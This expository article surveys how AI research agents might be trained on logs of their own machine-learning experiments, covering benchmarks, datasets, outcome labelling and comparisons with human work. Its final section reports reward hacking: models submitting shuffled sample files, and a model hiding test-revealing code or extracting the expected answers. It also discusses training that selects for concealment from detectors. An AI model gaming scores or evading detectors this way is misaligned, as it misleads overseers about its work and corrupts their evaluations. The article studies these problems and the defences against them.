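# Training AI research agents on the logs of their own experiments

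## What research agents record and why it might serve as training data

A research agent is a language model that writes code, runs experiments and decides the next step from the results. Machine learning suits such agents because its experiments are programs that a computer can run without a laboratory. Every run leaves a log of the model's text and commands, in order, and what the computer returned.

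Language models learn about research mostly from its products. Papers report results and omit most of the attempts behind them. Finished code omits failed experiments, debugging and incremental reasoning, according to *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026). Human records fill little of this gap. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) could reconstruct a usable sequence of decisions from commit histories for only about 4% of some 15,000 conference papers. Agents produce large amounts of the missing record as a by-product of their work. According to NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* (2026), three agents ran 850 experiments on the way to first place in a machine learning competition on Kaggle. The search system in *MLEvolve* (2026) allows up to 500 steps per task within 12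 hours. Logs like these might help train better research agents.

### One run, step by step

Suppose an agent has 24 hours to write a program that sorts photographs of leaves into five disease classes. (The task and all its numbers are invented.) It receives 20,000 labelled photographs and a set of unlabelled test photographs. It keeps 4,000 of the labelled photographs out of training and measures each program's accuracy on them, which is called the validation score.

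| Step | Operator | What the agent did | What the computer returned | Made from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | draft | Adapted a small pretrained image network | 0.871 | – |
| 2 | improve | Swapped in a larger network | Out-of-memory error, no score | 1 |
| 3 | debug | Processed fewer photographs at a time | 0.889 | 2 |
| 4 | improve | Gave rare diseases more weight in training | 0.888 | 3 |
| 5 | improve | Used photographs at higher resolution | 0.902 | 3 |
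| 6 | submit | Labelled the test photographs with program 5 | "File accepted", no score | 5 |

After the run, a grader compares the submission with the hidden test labels. The accuracy is 0.896, a little below the agent's own estimate and just above the bronze medal threshold of 0.894, but the agent does not learn either number.

Step 2 is a crash, an attempt that yields no valid result. It is not a dead end, because step 3 repaired it and the submission descends from the repair. Step 4 is a null result, a valid experiment that brought no improvement. It is also a dead end, because the agent went back to program 3 and nothing from step 4 reached the submission. If the agent had kept the new class weights and built step 5 on them, step 4 would still be a null result but not a dead end. These distinctions affect what can be learned from the log. A crash usually comes with an error message that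 helps explain it, a null result comes with only a number, and nobody can identify a dead end until the run is over.

Even calling the result null requires judgement. The two scores, 0.889 and 0.888, differ by four photographs out of 4,000, and each has a sampling error of about 0.005.

### Trajectory and search tree

The log, read in order, is a trajectory. Cai and colleagues define a trajectory as a sequence that alternates between an observation (files, tool output, scores) and the model's reasoning and action, up to a fixed number of rounds. Step 4 is part of the trajectory like any other step, and the agent had step 4's disappointing score available when it chose step 5.

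The last column of the table gives a different shape, a search tree, in which each program version points to the version it was made from:

```
1  draft      0.871
└─ 2  improve    crash
   └─ 3  debug      0.889
      ├─ 4  improve    0.888
      └─ 5  improve    0.902  → submission
```

Many scaffolds, the programs around the model that give it tools and memory, build this tree as they run. AIDE, an early and widely copied scaffold, keeps its scripts in such a tree and drafts, debugs and improves scripts at the promising nodes. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) separates the design's operators, which change a program, from its search policy, which picks the program to change.

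For training, it matters who decided to return to program 3 after step 4. Under a tree-search scaffold, a fixed rule made that decision, and the model only wrote the code for step 5. In one continuous session, the model itself decided to go back, so the decision is in its text and a student model could learn from it.

Continuous sessions now look competitive with explicit search. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) gave the same model 24 hours per task, either in one long session or under one of four search rules: always extend the newest program, always extend the best one, balance the two, or start afresh each time. No rule beat another by a statistically significant margin, and the single session won medals more often than any of them. On the share of human competitors beaten, its lead over two of the four rules was within the noise.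 With a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, an elaborate scaffold did better on average, though the error bars overlapped. If strong models keep working in long sessions, more of the available logs will be long trajectories, and a developer who wants the search tree will have to reconstruct it afterwards. The agent in *ScienceFlow* (ScienceFlow Team at Huawei, 2026) combines the two approaches. It works in sessions but can restore an archived workspace and branch off from there.

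### Benchmarks and AI-scientist pipelines

These logs come from two kinds of system. Machine learning engineering benchmarks set a fixed task and return a numerical score. AI-scientist pipelines go from an idea to a manuscript. *Pro$^2$ Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist and its second version as generating research ideas, running experiments and writing the paper, with the second version using tree search to manage its experimental branches.

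*ScienceFlow* writes V for the validation signal that an agent can observe during the work and U for the final worth of the result. The agent picks the state with the highest V, but that state is ultimately judged by U. In the leaf run, V was 0.902, which the agent measured on photographs it had set aside itself. U was 0.896, which the grader could compute only because somebody had held back the test labels. A pipeline that chooses its own question, data and baseline still gets a V from each experiment, but often there is no trusted U at the end, only a manuscript that someone has to read. Its logs may be closer to real research, but they are much harder to sort into good and bad.

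MLE-bench is the most common source of the first kind. *MLE-Bench* (2024) assembled 75 past Kaggle competitions and used their public leaderboards as human baselines. The main metric is the share of competitions in which the agent's submission would have won any medal. In a contest with a thousand or more teams, a bronze medal requires a top 10% finish. *Praxist* (2026) reports that 22 of the competitions are low difficulty, 38 medium and 15 high. The 22 low-difficulty competitions also serve as a cheaper version called Lite.

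The best system in the original paper, OpenAI's o1-preview model inside AIDE, reached bronze or better in 16.9% of the competitions. In spring 2026, the top entry on the official leaderboard scored 64.4%. The maintainers then paused submissions with a note dated 24 April 2026, according to *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026), an attempt to add an entry. That entry reports medals on 20 of 22 Lite tasks from a single run, but it replaces an official task on which its grader had returned no medal. The newest ranking therefore comes from a table of published results that Chen and colleagues compiled in November 2026. With a 24-hour limit, their own Pro² Agent and AIBuildAI-2 tie for first at 70.7%, followed by *ScienceFlow* at 70.2%. With 48 hours, Pro² Agent reaches 76.0%.

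Small differences in this table mean little. The entries use different models, hardware and time limits, and Pro² Agent's two figures come from one run each. Chen and colleagues call the table context rather than a controlled comparison. Brilliantov and colleagues add that the margins between published systems can be smaller than the spread between repeated runs of one system, and that three repeats over all 75 tasks take thousands of GPU hours. The rise from 17% to 70% in two years is far too large for such noise to explain, but it is unclear how much came from better models and how much from better scaffolds.

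### What training would do with the run

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce chosen example text. Applied to the leaf run, it shows the model the task and the log up to some step and adjusts the model's weights so that the agent's actual next move becomes more probable. Cai and colleagues minimise

−Σₜ log π(hₜ, aₜ | everything before step t)

where hₜ is the reasoning at step t, aₜ the action, and π the probability that the model assigns to them. The computer's replies appear only as context. The sum treats all steps alike, so the model learns to write step 4, which led nowhere, just as diligently as step 5.

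The developer selects runs for training by rejection sampling. The agent might attempt the leaf task fifty times, and the developer keeps only the attempts that won a medal. The example run cleared the medal cutoff by 0.002, so it is kept, including its crash and its null result. Cai and colleagues filter runs by improvement over a baseline program and by score relative to other attempts at the same task, and they drop very long runs. This filtering reduces about 34,000 trajectories to 17,000.

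Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on its own fresh attempts, weighted by the reward each one received. Suppose the model makes eight new attempts at the leaf task and their average accuracy is 0.880. An attempt that scores 0.896 has an advantage of +0.016, so training makes its text more likely, while one that scores 0.850 has an advantage of −0.030 and its text becomes less likely. Bad runs therefore contribute to training, whereas rejection sampling discards them. In the simplest version, though, every step of an attempt gets the same weight, so step 4 of a good run still gets credit for the success of step 5. RL also needs new runs after every update, which takes a lot of time and compute when one run lasts 24 hours.

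In distillation, a smaller student model learns to copy a leaf run produced by a stronger teacher. If the model itself or an earlier version of it produced the run, the data are self-generated. The computation can be identical in the two cases, and a developer can combine either one with rejection sampling, but the results support different conclusions. In the main experiments of Cai and colleagues, the teacher is GPT-5 and the students are Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so an improvement there is evidence that small models can learn to work the way a large one does. Whether a model can improve by training on its own logs is a separate and harder question.

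### Weak labels and wasted steps

Two difficulties make it hard to train a better agent on the logs. The first is that outcome labels, the scores or verdicts that decide what to learn from a run, are weak. Validation scores are noisy enough to mislead the agent about its own work. When Brilliantov and colleagues had the model start afresh each time and then submit the program with the best validation score, that program fell 6.8 percentile points short of the best one it had produced. Medals are coarse. *MLE-World* (2026) points out that 150 human teams share a perfect score on one MLE-bench task, so a submission at 0.99996 wins no medal. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, finds that most agent benchmarks reduce a run to a single pass or fail. In a re-run of one of them, models that tied on passes differed more than tenfold on the quantity the tests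 discarded. An agent can also raise its score without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking, and AI-scientist pipelines may have no trustworthy score at all.

The second difficulty is that most logged steps lead nowhere. The leaf run had one dead end in six steps, but real runs have a larger share. If a search uses all 500 steps of *MLEvolve*'s allowance and ends in a program twenty edits deep, some 480 of the steps contributed no code to the result, unless the search combined programs along the way. Many runs yield nothing. Cai and colleagues gave GPT-5 up to 256 attempts at each of 555 generated tasks. It improved on the baseline in every or nearly every attempt on 31.5% of the tasks and in only some attempts on 33.3%. On 22.2% it produced valid solutions that never beat the baseline, and on 13.0% it produced no valid solution. Training only on successes discards most of this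 computation and uses nothing from the tasks that the agent cannot yet do, while training on everything teaches the agent to imitate its failures. The two difficulties also make each other worse, because a noisy score can make a useful step look like a dead end.

Forecasts of automated AI research depend on how far developers can overcome these difficulties. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2-Codex (2025) already lists a 30-task version of MLE-bench under the heading "AI Self-Improvement". If agents can learn from their own logs, each generation's experiments help to train the next, and the supply of training data grows with the computing time available. If only distillation works, progress at the frontier has to come from another source, since the strongest agent has no better agent to copy. Better scaffolds may not provide that progress either. Brilliantov and colleagues found that, with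 a strong model and equal time, four elaborate open-source scaffolds did no better than a plain session, which suggests that performance depends mostly on the model and therefore on its training. Agents are not yet very good at training models themselves. On PostTrainBench, where an agent has to train a raw language model for a given purpose, the best result that Chen and colleagues list is 41.8, from Anthropic's Fable 5, compared with 51.1 for the versions that the models' developers released.

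## Recording runs: what the logs contain and what they lack

A log that is good enough for debugging a scaffold or reporting a score can still be useless for training. Supervised fine-tuning needs the exact text the model saw at each step and the exact text it wrote in reply. To choose which steps are worth learning from, a developer also needs information such as each step's cost and outcome. Developers can rarely recover this information if they didn't save it during the run, because repeating a 24-hour run is expensive and the repeat would take a different course anyway.

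### What to save at each step

A complete record of step 4 of the leaf run, the null result with the new class weights, could look like this (the entries are again fictitious):

| Field | Entry for step 4 | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Everything the model saw before it acted, word for word | Training on the step |
| Model's text | Its reasoning, its stated reason ("most errors are in the two rarest diseases") and its commands | Training on the step |
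| Code | The whole program, with a link to its parent, program 3 | Rebuilding the search tree |
| Output | The full training log, with warnings and errors | Finding the cause of a crash or a null result |
| Score | 0.888 on 4,000 validation photographs, with the predictions for the test photographs | Grading the step again later |
| Seeds | 17 for the data split, 4 for training | Measuring noise by repeating the step |
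| Compute | 1.6 hours on one GPU | Comparing attempts by cost |
| Fate | Valid, but no later program builds on it | Identifying dead ends |

The log needs a separate entry for the model's input because scaffolds do not always show a model its raw history. *Camyla* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that condenses each finished trial into two or three sentences and hides the raw execution log from later agents. If a developer trains on the full log instead of the summaries, the student learns to make decisions from information that the original agent did not have.

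Codex, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, works in a single directory and keeps no record of branches, so abandoned code is easily lost. In *TraceML*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore ran the version-control program Git alongside it to save the directory's successive states. They could then grade each version on MLE-bench's hidden test labels, whereas the benchmark normally grades only the final submission. In the leaf run, the same procedure would give a test accuracy for programs 1, 3 and 4 as well as for program 5. Saving every state produces many duplicates, but a developer can remove them later. One Codex run left 1,290 graded commits, which came down to 16 distinct versions.

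The stated reason matters most when the code does something else. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, the task was to outline the optic disc in photographs of the eye, scored by Dice, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines from 0 to 1. A proposal called for a module that adapts its resolution to the complexity of each image region. The first attempt scored 0.610, far below the baseline of 0.714, but the coding agent had used a fixed grid instead of the proposed module. Three trials later, an agent built a version that did adapt, and it scored 0.799. A reader who saw only the idea and the first score would probably conclude that the idea fails. Comparing the proposal with the code shows that the first attempt hadn't tested it.

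### When the reasoning is missing

Cai and colleagues train their students on the reasoning hₜ and the action aₜ together. If a model's provider returns only a summary of its reasoning, or nothing at all, the log has no hₜ. A student can still learn the actions, but not the reasons for them. Suppose the leaf agent went back to program 3 because it judged the difference of 0.001 to be noise and preferred the simpler program. Without the reasoning, the log shows only a slightly lower score followed by a return to program 3, and a student could just as well learn to go back to an earlier program after every small drop.

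A second language model can write plausible reasons afterwards, but these are guesses, and training on them is partly distillation from that model. Even coarse guesses are often wrong. Yan and colleagues had language models infer the purpose of code edits, such as debugging or optimisation, from the changes themselves. Two models choosing among six categories had a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A human check of 100 labels confirmed 81.

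Developers who run an open-weight model on their own machines can record every token, as can laboratories that train their own models. This gives self-generated data an advantage over data from a stronger model accessed through another company's API, because that company may withhold the model's reasoning.

### CamylaTrace-232k

Gao and colleagues have published the logs of an AI-scientist pipeline as CamylaTrace-232k. The pipeline works on medical image segmentation, which means marking structures such as organs or tumours pixel by pixel. It takes a dataset and produces a finished manuscript without human help. They ran it on 31 datasets from articles that the journal *Scientific Data* published in 2025, a choice meant to ensure that the language models did not already know good solutions. The pipeline went through all 31 datasets twice, with DeepSeek V3.2 proposing the research ideas in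 one run and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the other. The 62 experiments took about 28 days on eight GPUs.

Each experiment starts from whichever of 14 established networks performs best on the dataset. The system searches the literature and writes up to three proposals for new network designs, with up to ten trials for each. In every trial, two coding agents receive the same instructions and independently write a new version. The system trains both, continues from the one with the higher Dice score and records the other's result in its memory. After a disappointing trial, a diagnostic agent suggests five different changes, at least one of which must address parts of the proposal that the code omits or simplifies.

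An experiment counts as a success if at least one trial beats the baseline's Dice score by more than 0.5 percentage points, or stays within 0.5 points of it and has a smaller boundary error. By this rule, 40 of the 62 experiments succeeded, 13 of them because of the boundary error. The system also used this comparison with the baseline to guide its search, so the outcome labels are not independent of its choices.

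The release contains 232,499 events from 2,865 coding sessions, along with 1,343 code snapshots and written summaries of the sessions. An event is a system prompt, an instruction to the agent, the agent's reasoning and command, or the computer's output. The release covers only the experimental search, not the later stages in which the system tests the parts of a winning design and writes the paper.

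The documentation leaves some doubt about whether the logs are suitable for training. In the sample event that Gao and colleagues print, the model's message is 27,750 characters long, but the event records only its length and a preview of its opening words. If the released files store messages this way, they lack the text that a student model would have to reproduce. The documentation also doesn't mention links from a program to its parent. File names contain a time and a fingerprint of the content, so a developer could recover the order of the programs but not the search tree.

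The release probably also lacks a separate file for the losing agent's program in each trial. The two runs comprised 1,377 trials, and the paper reports more than 2,700 implementations, or about two per trial, but the release has only 1,343 snapshots, or about one per trial. The losing agent's session seems to be included, since there are about two sessions per trial. These pairs of sessions could be valuable because the two agents started from the same code and instructions and obtained different scores.

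Gao and colleagues do not give an overall share of failed trials, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The 22 unsuccessful experiments were allowed up to 30 trials each, and by definition none of those trials beat the baseline. The 40 successful experiments needed about seven trials on average to reach their first success. If the unsuccessful experiments used most of their allowed trials, well over half of the 1,377 trials brought no improvement on the baseline. The unsuccessful experiments also used 2,867 GPU-hours, slightly more than the successful ones.

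Results vary a great deal between experiments. On a set of intestinal scans, the system had no success in any of the 60 trials across the two runs. For the optic disc, the paper lists 30 new trials, of which 14 beat the baseline. Only about half of these 14 are labeled "success", and most of the others are labeled "underperforming". A log with such labels also needs to record the score each trial was compared against.

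Gao and colleagues suggest training research agents as one use of the collection, but they report no such training, so the collection is not yet evidence that this can be done.

### OpenSciDER-SFT-8K

Another collection has already been used as training data. Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SciDER*, built a system of cooperating agents that propose ideas, analyse data, run experiments and criticise the results. They published 8,532 of the system's trajectories as OpenSciDER-SFT-8K and fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B on them. The same model produced 2,678 of these trajectories while working on four data science and science benchmarks, so that part of the data is self-generated, apart from the scaffold that organised the work.

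The collection contains less experimentation than the total suggests. Agents that review or approve the work of others produced 3,982 trajectories, while the main experiment agent produced 947. The experiment agent's trajectories average 248,000 tokens, so Lin and colleagues had to cut every tool output to 512 tokens, which removes most of the content of long error messages and training logs. They also split the trajectories into segments of 16,384 tokens. Without the cuts to tool outputs, an average experiment would fill about fifteen segments. When a student model trains on a late segment, its context does not include the early failures that explain that segment.

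The Hugging Face card for the dataset in the *SciDER* collection lists columns for identifiers, the source file and the messages, but none for a score. Anyone who wants to select runs by outcome has to search the messages for results or grade the work again. According to the card, some trajectories come from the fine-tuned model, OpenSciDER-27B, so the published training data cannot be exactly what that model was first fine-tuned on. A separate part of the dataset contains test runs on MLE-bench and five other benchmarks. A developer who trains on the whole collection can no longer use those benchmarks as a clean test.

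OpenSciDER-27B won medals on 54.5% of the MLE-bench Lite tasks inside the SciDER scaffold, a strong result for a model of its size. Lin and colleagues do not report how the original Qwen model performs in the same scaffold, so readers cannot tell whether training raised or lowered the score, or by how much.

### People and agents on the same competitions

Complete logs can still contain poor work, which is easier to judge if we know how competent people approach the same tasks. In TraceML, Yan and colleagues collected human and agent work on Kaggle competitions in a single format, a sequence of code versions with times and, where available, scores. The human part has 4,465 trajectories from 134 competitions, which they reconstructed from public notebook histories. Kaggle evidently preserves more trial and error than the repositories behind research papers, few of which Gong and colleagues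 could use.

The agent part has 207 trajectories from seven of these competitions, which also have 430 human trajectories. The agent trajectories are 18 Codex runs and 189 branches from only 13 MLEvolve searches. Both agents used gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the same task description. The main comparison uses ten Codex runs and three MLEvolve searches, each limited to twelve hours.

| | Humans | Codex | MLEvolve |
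|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that change direction | 25% | 9% | 58% |
| Versions that return to abandoned work | 9.1% (higher-ranked), 7.2% (others) | 1 of 658 | 0 of 344 |
| Setbacks after which the score recovered | 79% (higher-ranked), 72% (others) | 89% | 41% |
| Share of activity spent on combining models | 6.3% | 19.7% | 6.0% |
| Share spent on changing or training models | 21.9% | 16.8% | 38.4% |

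A change of direction, or pivot, is an edit that replaces the underlying model, the representation of the data, the training objective or the validation scheme. In the leaf run, the larger network in step 2 might qualify, but the new class weights in step 4 are closer to tuning. MLEvolve pivots more than twice as often as people, and Codex much less often than people. More pivots are not necessarily better. Yan and colleagues gave each of the three edits after a pivot +1 if the score improved and −1 if it declined. The average was +0.089 for humans and −0.008 for MLEvolve. After a pivot, Codex gained about as much as people did.

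The 9% pivot rate for Codex is uncertain. Another table in the paper gives 2.8% for the pooled edits of all ten runs, and Yan and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The six longest runs had rates between 1.6% and 4.8%, while two runs with only seven and eight edits had rates of about 60%. On either figure, Codex pivots far less often than people do. When Yan and colleagues compared only versions in a similar state, people still pivoted three times as often as Codex.

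Humans and Codex differ more in how often they return to earlier work. A version counts as a return if it resembles an older version more than it resembles its immediate predecessor, and the work between the two had moved away from both. Among higher-ranked humans, 78% of returns ended with a better score than the older version. Codex made one return, but would have made about 60 at the human rate. It did recover from most setbacks, but only by continuing to tune its current version.

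For MLEvolve, the zero partly reflects how Yan and colleagues read its search tree. They treat each path from the root to a final program as a separate trajectory. If the search policy backtracks from a program to its parent, the next program comes directly after the parent on a new path, so the path doesn't show the return. Similarly, the leaf run's path 1–2–3–5 contains no trace of step 4. This explanation does not apply to Codex, whose versions are in chronological order.

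An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, and people usually improve theirs by adding models. In 78% of its ensemble edits, Codex only adjusted the weights of the models it already had. When people add or change a model, the next version is 6.4 percentage points more likely to be an improvement, and when they re-weight, it is 5.8 points less likely. In the Codex runs, neither kind of edit affected the chance of an improvement.

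### What a planning prompt changed

Yan and colleagues turned their findings into a prompt of about a thousand tokens. It tells Codex to validate carefully, start an ensemble early, add members to it and avoid long series of small tweaks. Codex received the prompt at the start and a reminder every 30 minutes. In a control condition it received reminders without the planning advice. The best test scores were as follows, with two values where there were two runs:

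| Competition | Measure | Standard prompt | Planning prompt | Reminders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| commonlit | Error (lower is better) | 0.510 | 0.505, 0.517 | 0.512 |
| hms | Divergence (lower is better) | 1.050 | 0.718 | 1.377 |
| equity | C-index | 0.675 | 0.670, 0.680 | 0.670 |
| gquest | Rank correlation | 0.371 | 0.429 | 0.388 |
| aes2 | Weighted agreement | 0.771 | 0.817, 0.808 | 0.796 |
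| ranzcr | AUC | 0.545 | 0.877 | 0.583 |
| amex | Competition's own score | 0.023 | 0.781 | 0.022 |

Scores improved on five competitions and stayed within the noise on commonlit and equity. In the two largest gains, on ranzcr and amex, the prompt may have fixed runs that had gone wrong rather than improved competent ones. The standard run on ranzcr had learned almost nothing, with an AUC of about 0.5, the same as random guessing, and the standard run on amex scored close to zero. Yan and colleagues also write that reminders without advice never beat the standard prompt, but their own figures show the reminders beating it on gquest, aes2 and ranzcr by more than their noise estimate of about 0.01. The advice still added more than the reminders did on all three.

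The prompt changed the behaviour it named. Re-weighting fell to about a fifth of its earlier frequency. Codex had almost never made small early edits, but with the prompt it made them more often than the best humans did. Some instructions went too far. Codex stopped using a single validation set altogether, although leading competitors use one in about a quarter of their versions. Other instructions had little effect because Codex already followed them.

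People switch between kinds of work, such as preparing data, training and validation, on 13% to 14% of their steps. Codex did so on 7.1% of steps with the standard prompt and on 2.2% with the planning prompt. The planning prompt told it to cycle through these kinds of work, so the instruction alone is evidently not enough to make it switch as often as people do.

### Limits of the comparison

The main reason not to generalise from these results is that the model was small. A stronger model might pivot more sensibly or keep track of work it had abandoned. Long sessions did well in Brilliantov and colleagues' experiments, which shows that an agent can perform well without explicit search in its scaffold. The sample was also small, with seven competitions and thirteen agent runs, and the prompt experiment had one or two runs per condition.

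The human trajectories have different weaknesses. Public notebooks contain only the versions people chose to save, not what they tried on their own computers. People also worked over days or weeks rather than twelve hours. Some changes of direction that look bold may be the result of many unrecorded experiments. Almost a quarter of the human trajectories contain code nearly identical to another notebook's, since participants often start from shared templates.

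What counts as a version also differs between Codex and humans. For Codex, a version is a state of the program that produced a submission. A crash that Codex fixed before its next submission is therefore not recorded as a version, which could help explain why only 1.5% of its recorded edits fix an error, compared with 11.1% for humans. When Yan and colleagues repeated the comparison using only human versions that had a score, the gap in debugging shrank from 11.4 to 8.0 percentage points.

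### What a student would copy

In supervised fine-tuning, the common moves in a log contribute most to the training signal. A model trained on these Codex logs would learn to adjust ensemble weights repeatedly. It would hardly learn to reopen abandoned work, because the logs contain only one example in 658 versions. A model trained on the MLEvolve logs would learn to change direction more often than people do, with no benefit on average. Keeping only the successful runs does not solve this, because selection cannot add a behaviour that none of the runs contains.

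The scaffold also shapes these habits. In the first ten trials on the intestinal scans, Gao and colleagues' system tried ten variants of a single design. The best reached a Dice score of 0.676, below the baseline of 0.718. The coding agents could not abandon the design because the scaffold had assigned all ten trials to the same proposal, but a model trained on those sessions would still learn to persist with a failing idea.

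Developers can check for such habits before they train. Yan and colleagues released a program that converts a command-line agent's logs into their format and compares them with the human records within minutes. They have used it on five scaffolds, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI. If the logs are narrow, a developer can collect more varied ones by changing the scaffold, the model or the instructions. The planning prompt made Codex's ensemble work more varied, but it also made Codex switch between kinds of work even less often.

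Human records contain the missing pivots and returns, but they are poor material for direct imitation. They include no reasoning, more than half of the versions have no score, and Yan and colleagues removed the notebooks' execution outputs to protect personal data. A student model could learn from them which kind of change tends to follow another, but not how to read and respond to an error message.

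## Labelling outcomes when scores are noisy, gamed or missing

Even with a complete log, a developer has to decide which steps worked. Developers usually judge this by the score, but chance can distort it, the agent can game it, and open-ended research often has no score. These problems need different remedies. For example, repeating an experiment corrects errors caused by chance but not those caused by gaming, since the same trick will usually work again.

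### Successes that are only luck

Suppose an agent's logs contain 1,000 edits to working programs, of which 100 truly help. (All numbers here are invented.) An edit counts as successful if the validation score rises by more than a set margin. Of the 100 helpful edits, 60 pass this test. Of the other 900, 10%, or 90, pass by chance. Only 40% of the 150 edits counted as successful are therefore real improvements, and a model that imitates all 150 mostly imitates changes that didn't help.

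Error rates like these could easily occur in the leaf task. Each validation score had a sampling error of about 0.005, so the difference between two scores has an error of about 0.007 if the two errors are independent. With a margin of 0.009, 10% of edits with no effect will pass. An edit needs a true gain of about 0.011 to pass 60% of the time, and few single edits improve the score that much. Two programs tested on the same photographs share part of their error, which makes the comparison more precise, but differences between training seeds add noise.

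The developer can repeat the 150 edits that passed and keep only those that pass again. This leaves 36 helpful edits and 9 others, so 80% of the remaining successes are real. The developer doesn't need to rerun the edits that failed, because they can't pass both runs. If each run takes 1.6 GPU-hours, as in step 4 of the leaf run, the repeats take 240 GPU-hours, compared with 1,600 for repeating everything.

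| Rule for success | Helpful edits kept (of 100) | Other edits kept (of 900) | Share that are real | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes once | 60 | 90 | 40% | 1,000 |
| Passes twice in a row | 36 | 9 | 80% | 1,150 |
| Passes three times in a row | 22 | 1 | 96% | 1,195 |
| Passes at least two of three | 65 | 25 | 72% | 2,210 |

Stricter rules lose helpful edits. Requiring an edit to pass twice in a row excludes 64 of the 100 helpful ones, whereas the two-of-three rule keeps most of them but needs almost twice as many runs. The failure label stays fairly reliable under both rules because most edits do not help. Under the twice-in-a-row rule, 93% of the edits labelled as failures are unhelpful.

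The second run has to be independent of the first. An edit that suits the 4,000 validation photographs by chance will probably pass again on the same photographs, so the developer needs a new data split as well as a new training seed. Even then, false successes are common when few edits help. If only 2% do, the same test gives 12 real successes and 98 false ones, and a second run raises the share of successes that are real from 11% to only 42%. Labels from the same test therefore get worse as an agent approaches the best possible score on a task, because fewer edits help.

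Picking the best of many runs causes a related error. If 256 equally good runs have scores that differ only by independent, normally distributed noise, the best will score about 2.8 standard deviations above the average. On the leaf task, 256 programs with a true accuracy of 0.889 would yield a top score of about 0.903, slightly above the 0.902 of the program that won the medal. This sample size is realistic, since Cai and colleagues made up to 256 attempts per task.

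In practice some programs really are better than others, so the winner is usually both good and lucky. If both the true quality and the noise follow normal distributions, the expected real part of a run's lead over the average is

lead × σ²(quality) / (σ²(quality) + σ²(noise)).

When quality and noise vary equally across runs, half of the winner's lead is luck. A developer can detect this by measuring the chosen runs again on new data and seeing their scores drop.

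The usual remedy is to choose on one dataset and grade on another. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) does this in a benchmark built from seven research competitions at machine learning conferences. It saves a snapshot after every change the agent makes, picks the one with the best development score and measures it on hidden test data. But it then reports the best of eight trials. If the best trial is chosen by test score, luck again raises the reported score, by about 1.4 standard deviations of the noise.

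Lucky scores can also distort later rewards. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model trained with RL to draft, improve, debug and combine machine learning programs. On each task, the best score so far normally sets the top of the reward range. If that score was lucky, later programs of the same quality receive less than the full reward.

### Scores that the agent has gamed

In early RL experiments for *Frontis-MA1*, the reward on difficult tasks soon levelled off at a very low value. The developers looked at individual cases and found reward hacking, especially by the smaller models. A typical program randomly shuffled the sample submission, a file that shows the required format, and submitted the result.

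Training reinforces this trick when honest attempts crash. Suppose seven of eight attempts at the leaf task crash and receive a reward of 0, while the eighth submits shuffled labels. With five equally common classes, about 20% of those labels will be right by chance, for a reward of about 0.2. The average reward is then 0.025, so the shuffled file has an advantage of +0.175. The medal-winning attempt in the earlier RL example had an advantage of only +0.016, because the attempts it was compared with were nearly as good.

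As a countermeasure, the developers had o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, inspect each program before it ran. If o3-mini found a hack, the system skipped the run and assigned a reward of −0.5. In the leaf example, the shuffled file's advantage would become −0.44, and each crash would have an advantage of +0.06. Skipping the run also saves computing time. The appendix that describes the check gives no error rates for o3-mini, so it is unclear how many subtler hacks still earned a reward and how many legitimate programs received the penalty.

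A shuffled file earns only a low score, but stronger models have found tricks that look like complete success. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the environment or used a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

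METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The result depended heavily on how METR labelled the cheating attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
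| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The attempts are the same in every row, so the labels alone account for the more than twentyfold difference. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. Discarding the suspicious runs left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks. A developer who cleaned a training set this way would also lose examples of the hardest work.

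An undetected hack enters the training data as a success. As an invented example, suppose a model cheats on 5% of its attempts at a hard task and always gets a passing score when it does. Honest attempts succeed 5% of the time, and a detector catches 80% of the cheating. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 involve cheating and 10 of those escape detection, while the 950 honest attempts produce about 48 successes. Cheating therefore makes up 17% of the accepted successes, compared with 5% of the attempts. If the model then learns to cheat as often as its training examples do, and nothing else changes, cheating makes up 46% of accepted successes in the next round and 77% in the one after that.

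Each round multiplies the odds of cheating by m/h, where m is the share of cheating that escapes detection and h is the success rate of honest attempts. The factor here is 0.2/0.05 = 4. On an easy task where honest attempts succeed 80% of the time, it would be 0.25, and cheating would die out. On the hard task, the detector would have to catch more than 95% of the cheating to stop its growth.

The cases that spread are also the ones the detector is worst at recognising, so training can select for concealment. METR has a similar concern that future models showing far fewer signs of misconduct may only have learned to evade detection. It welcomes OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training would put pressure on the model to hide its intentions. For the same reason, a developer who penalises hacks during training should keep a separate detector that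 is not used in training.

Removing the opportunity to game scores may be more effective. In *RSI-Master*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which agents train language models. Agents given similar tasks on PostTrainBench had trained on test questions or substituted a different model for the one they were meant to train. *RSI-Master*'s agents can act only through a fixed set of commands and cannot change the evaluator. The agents that run experiments see total scores but not the protected test questions.

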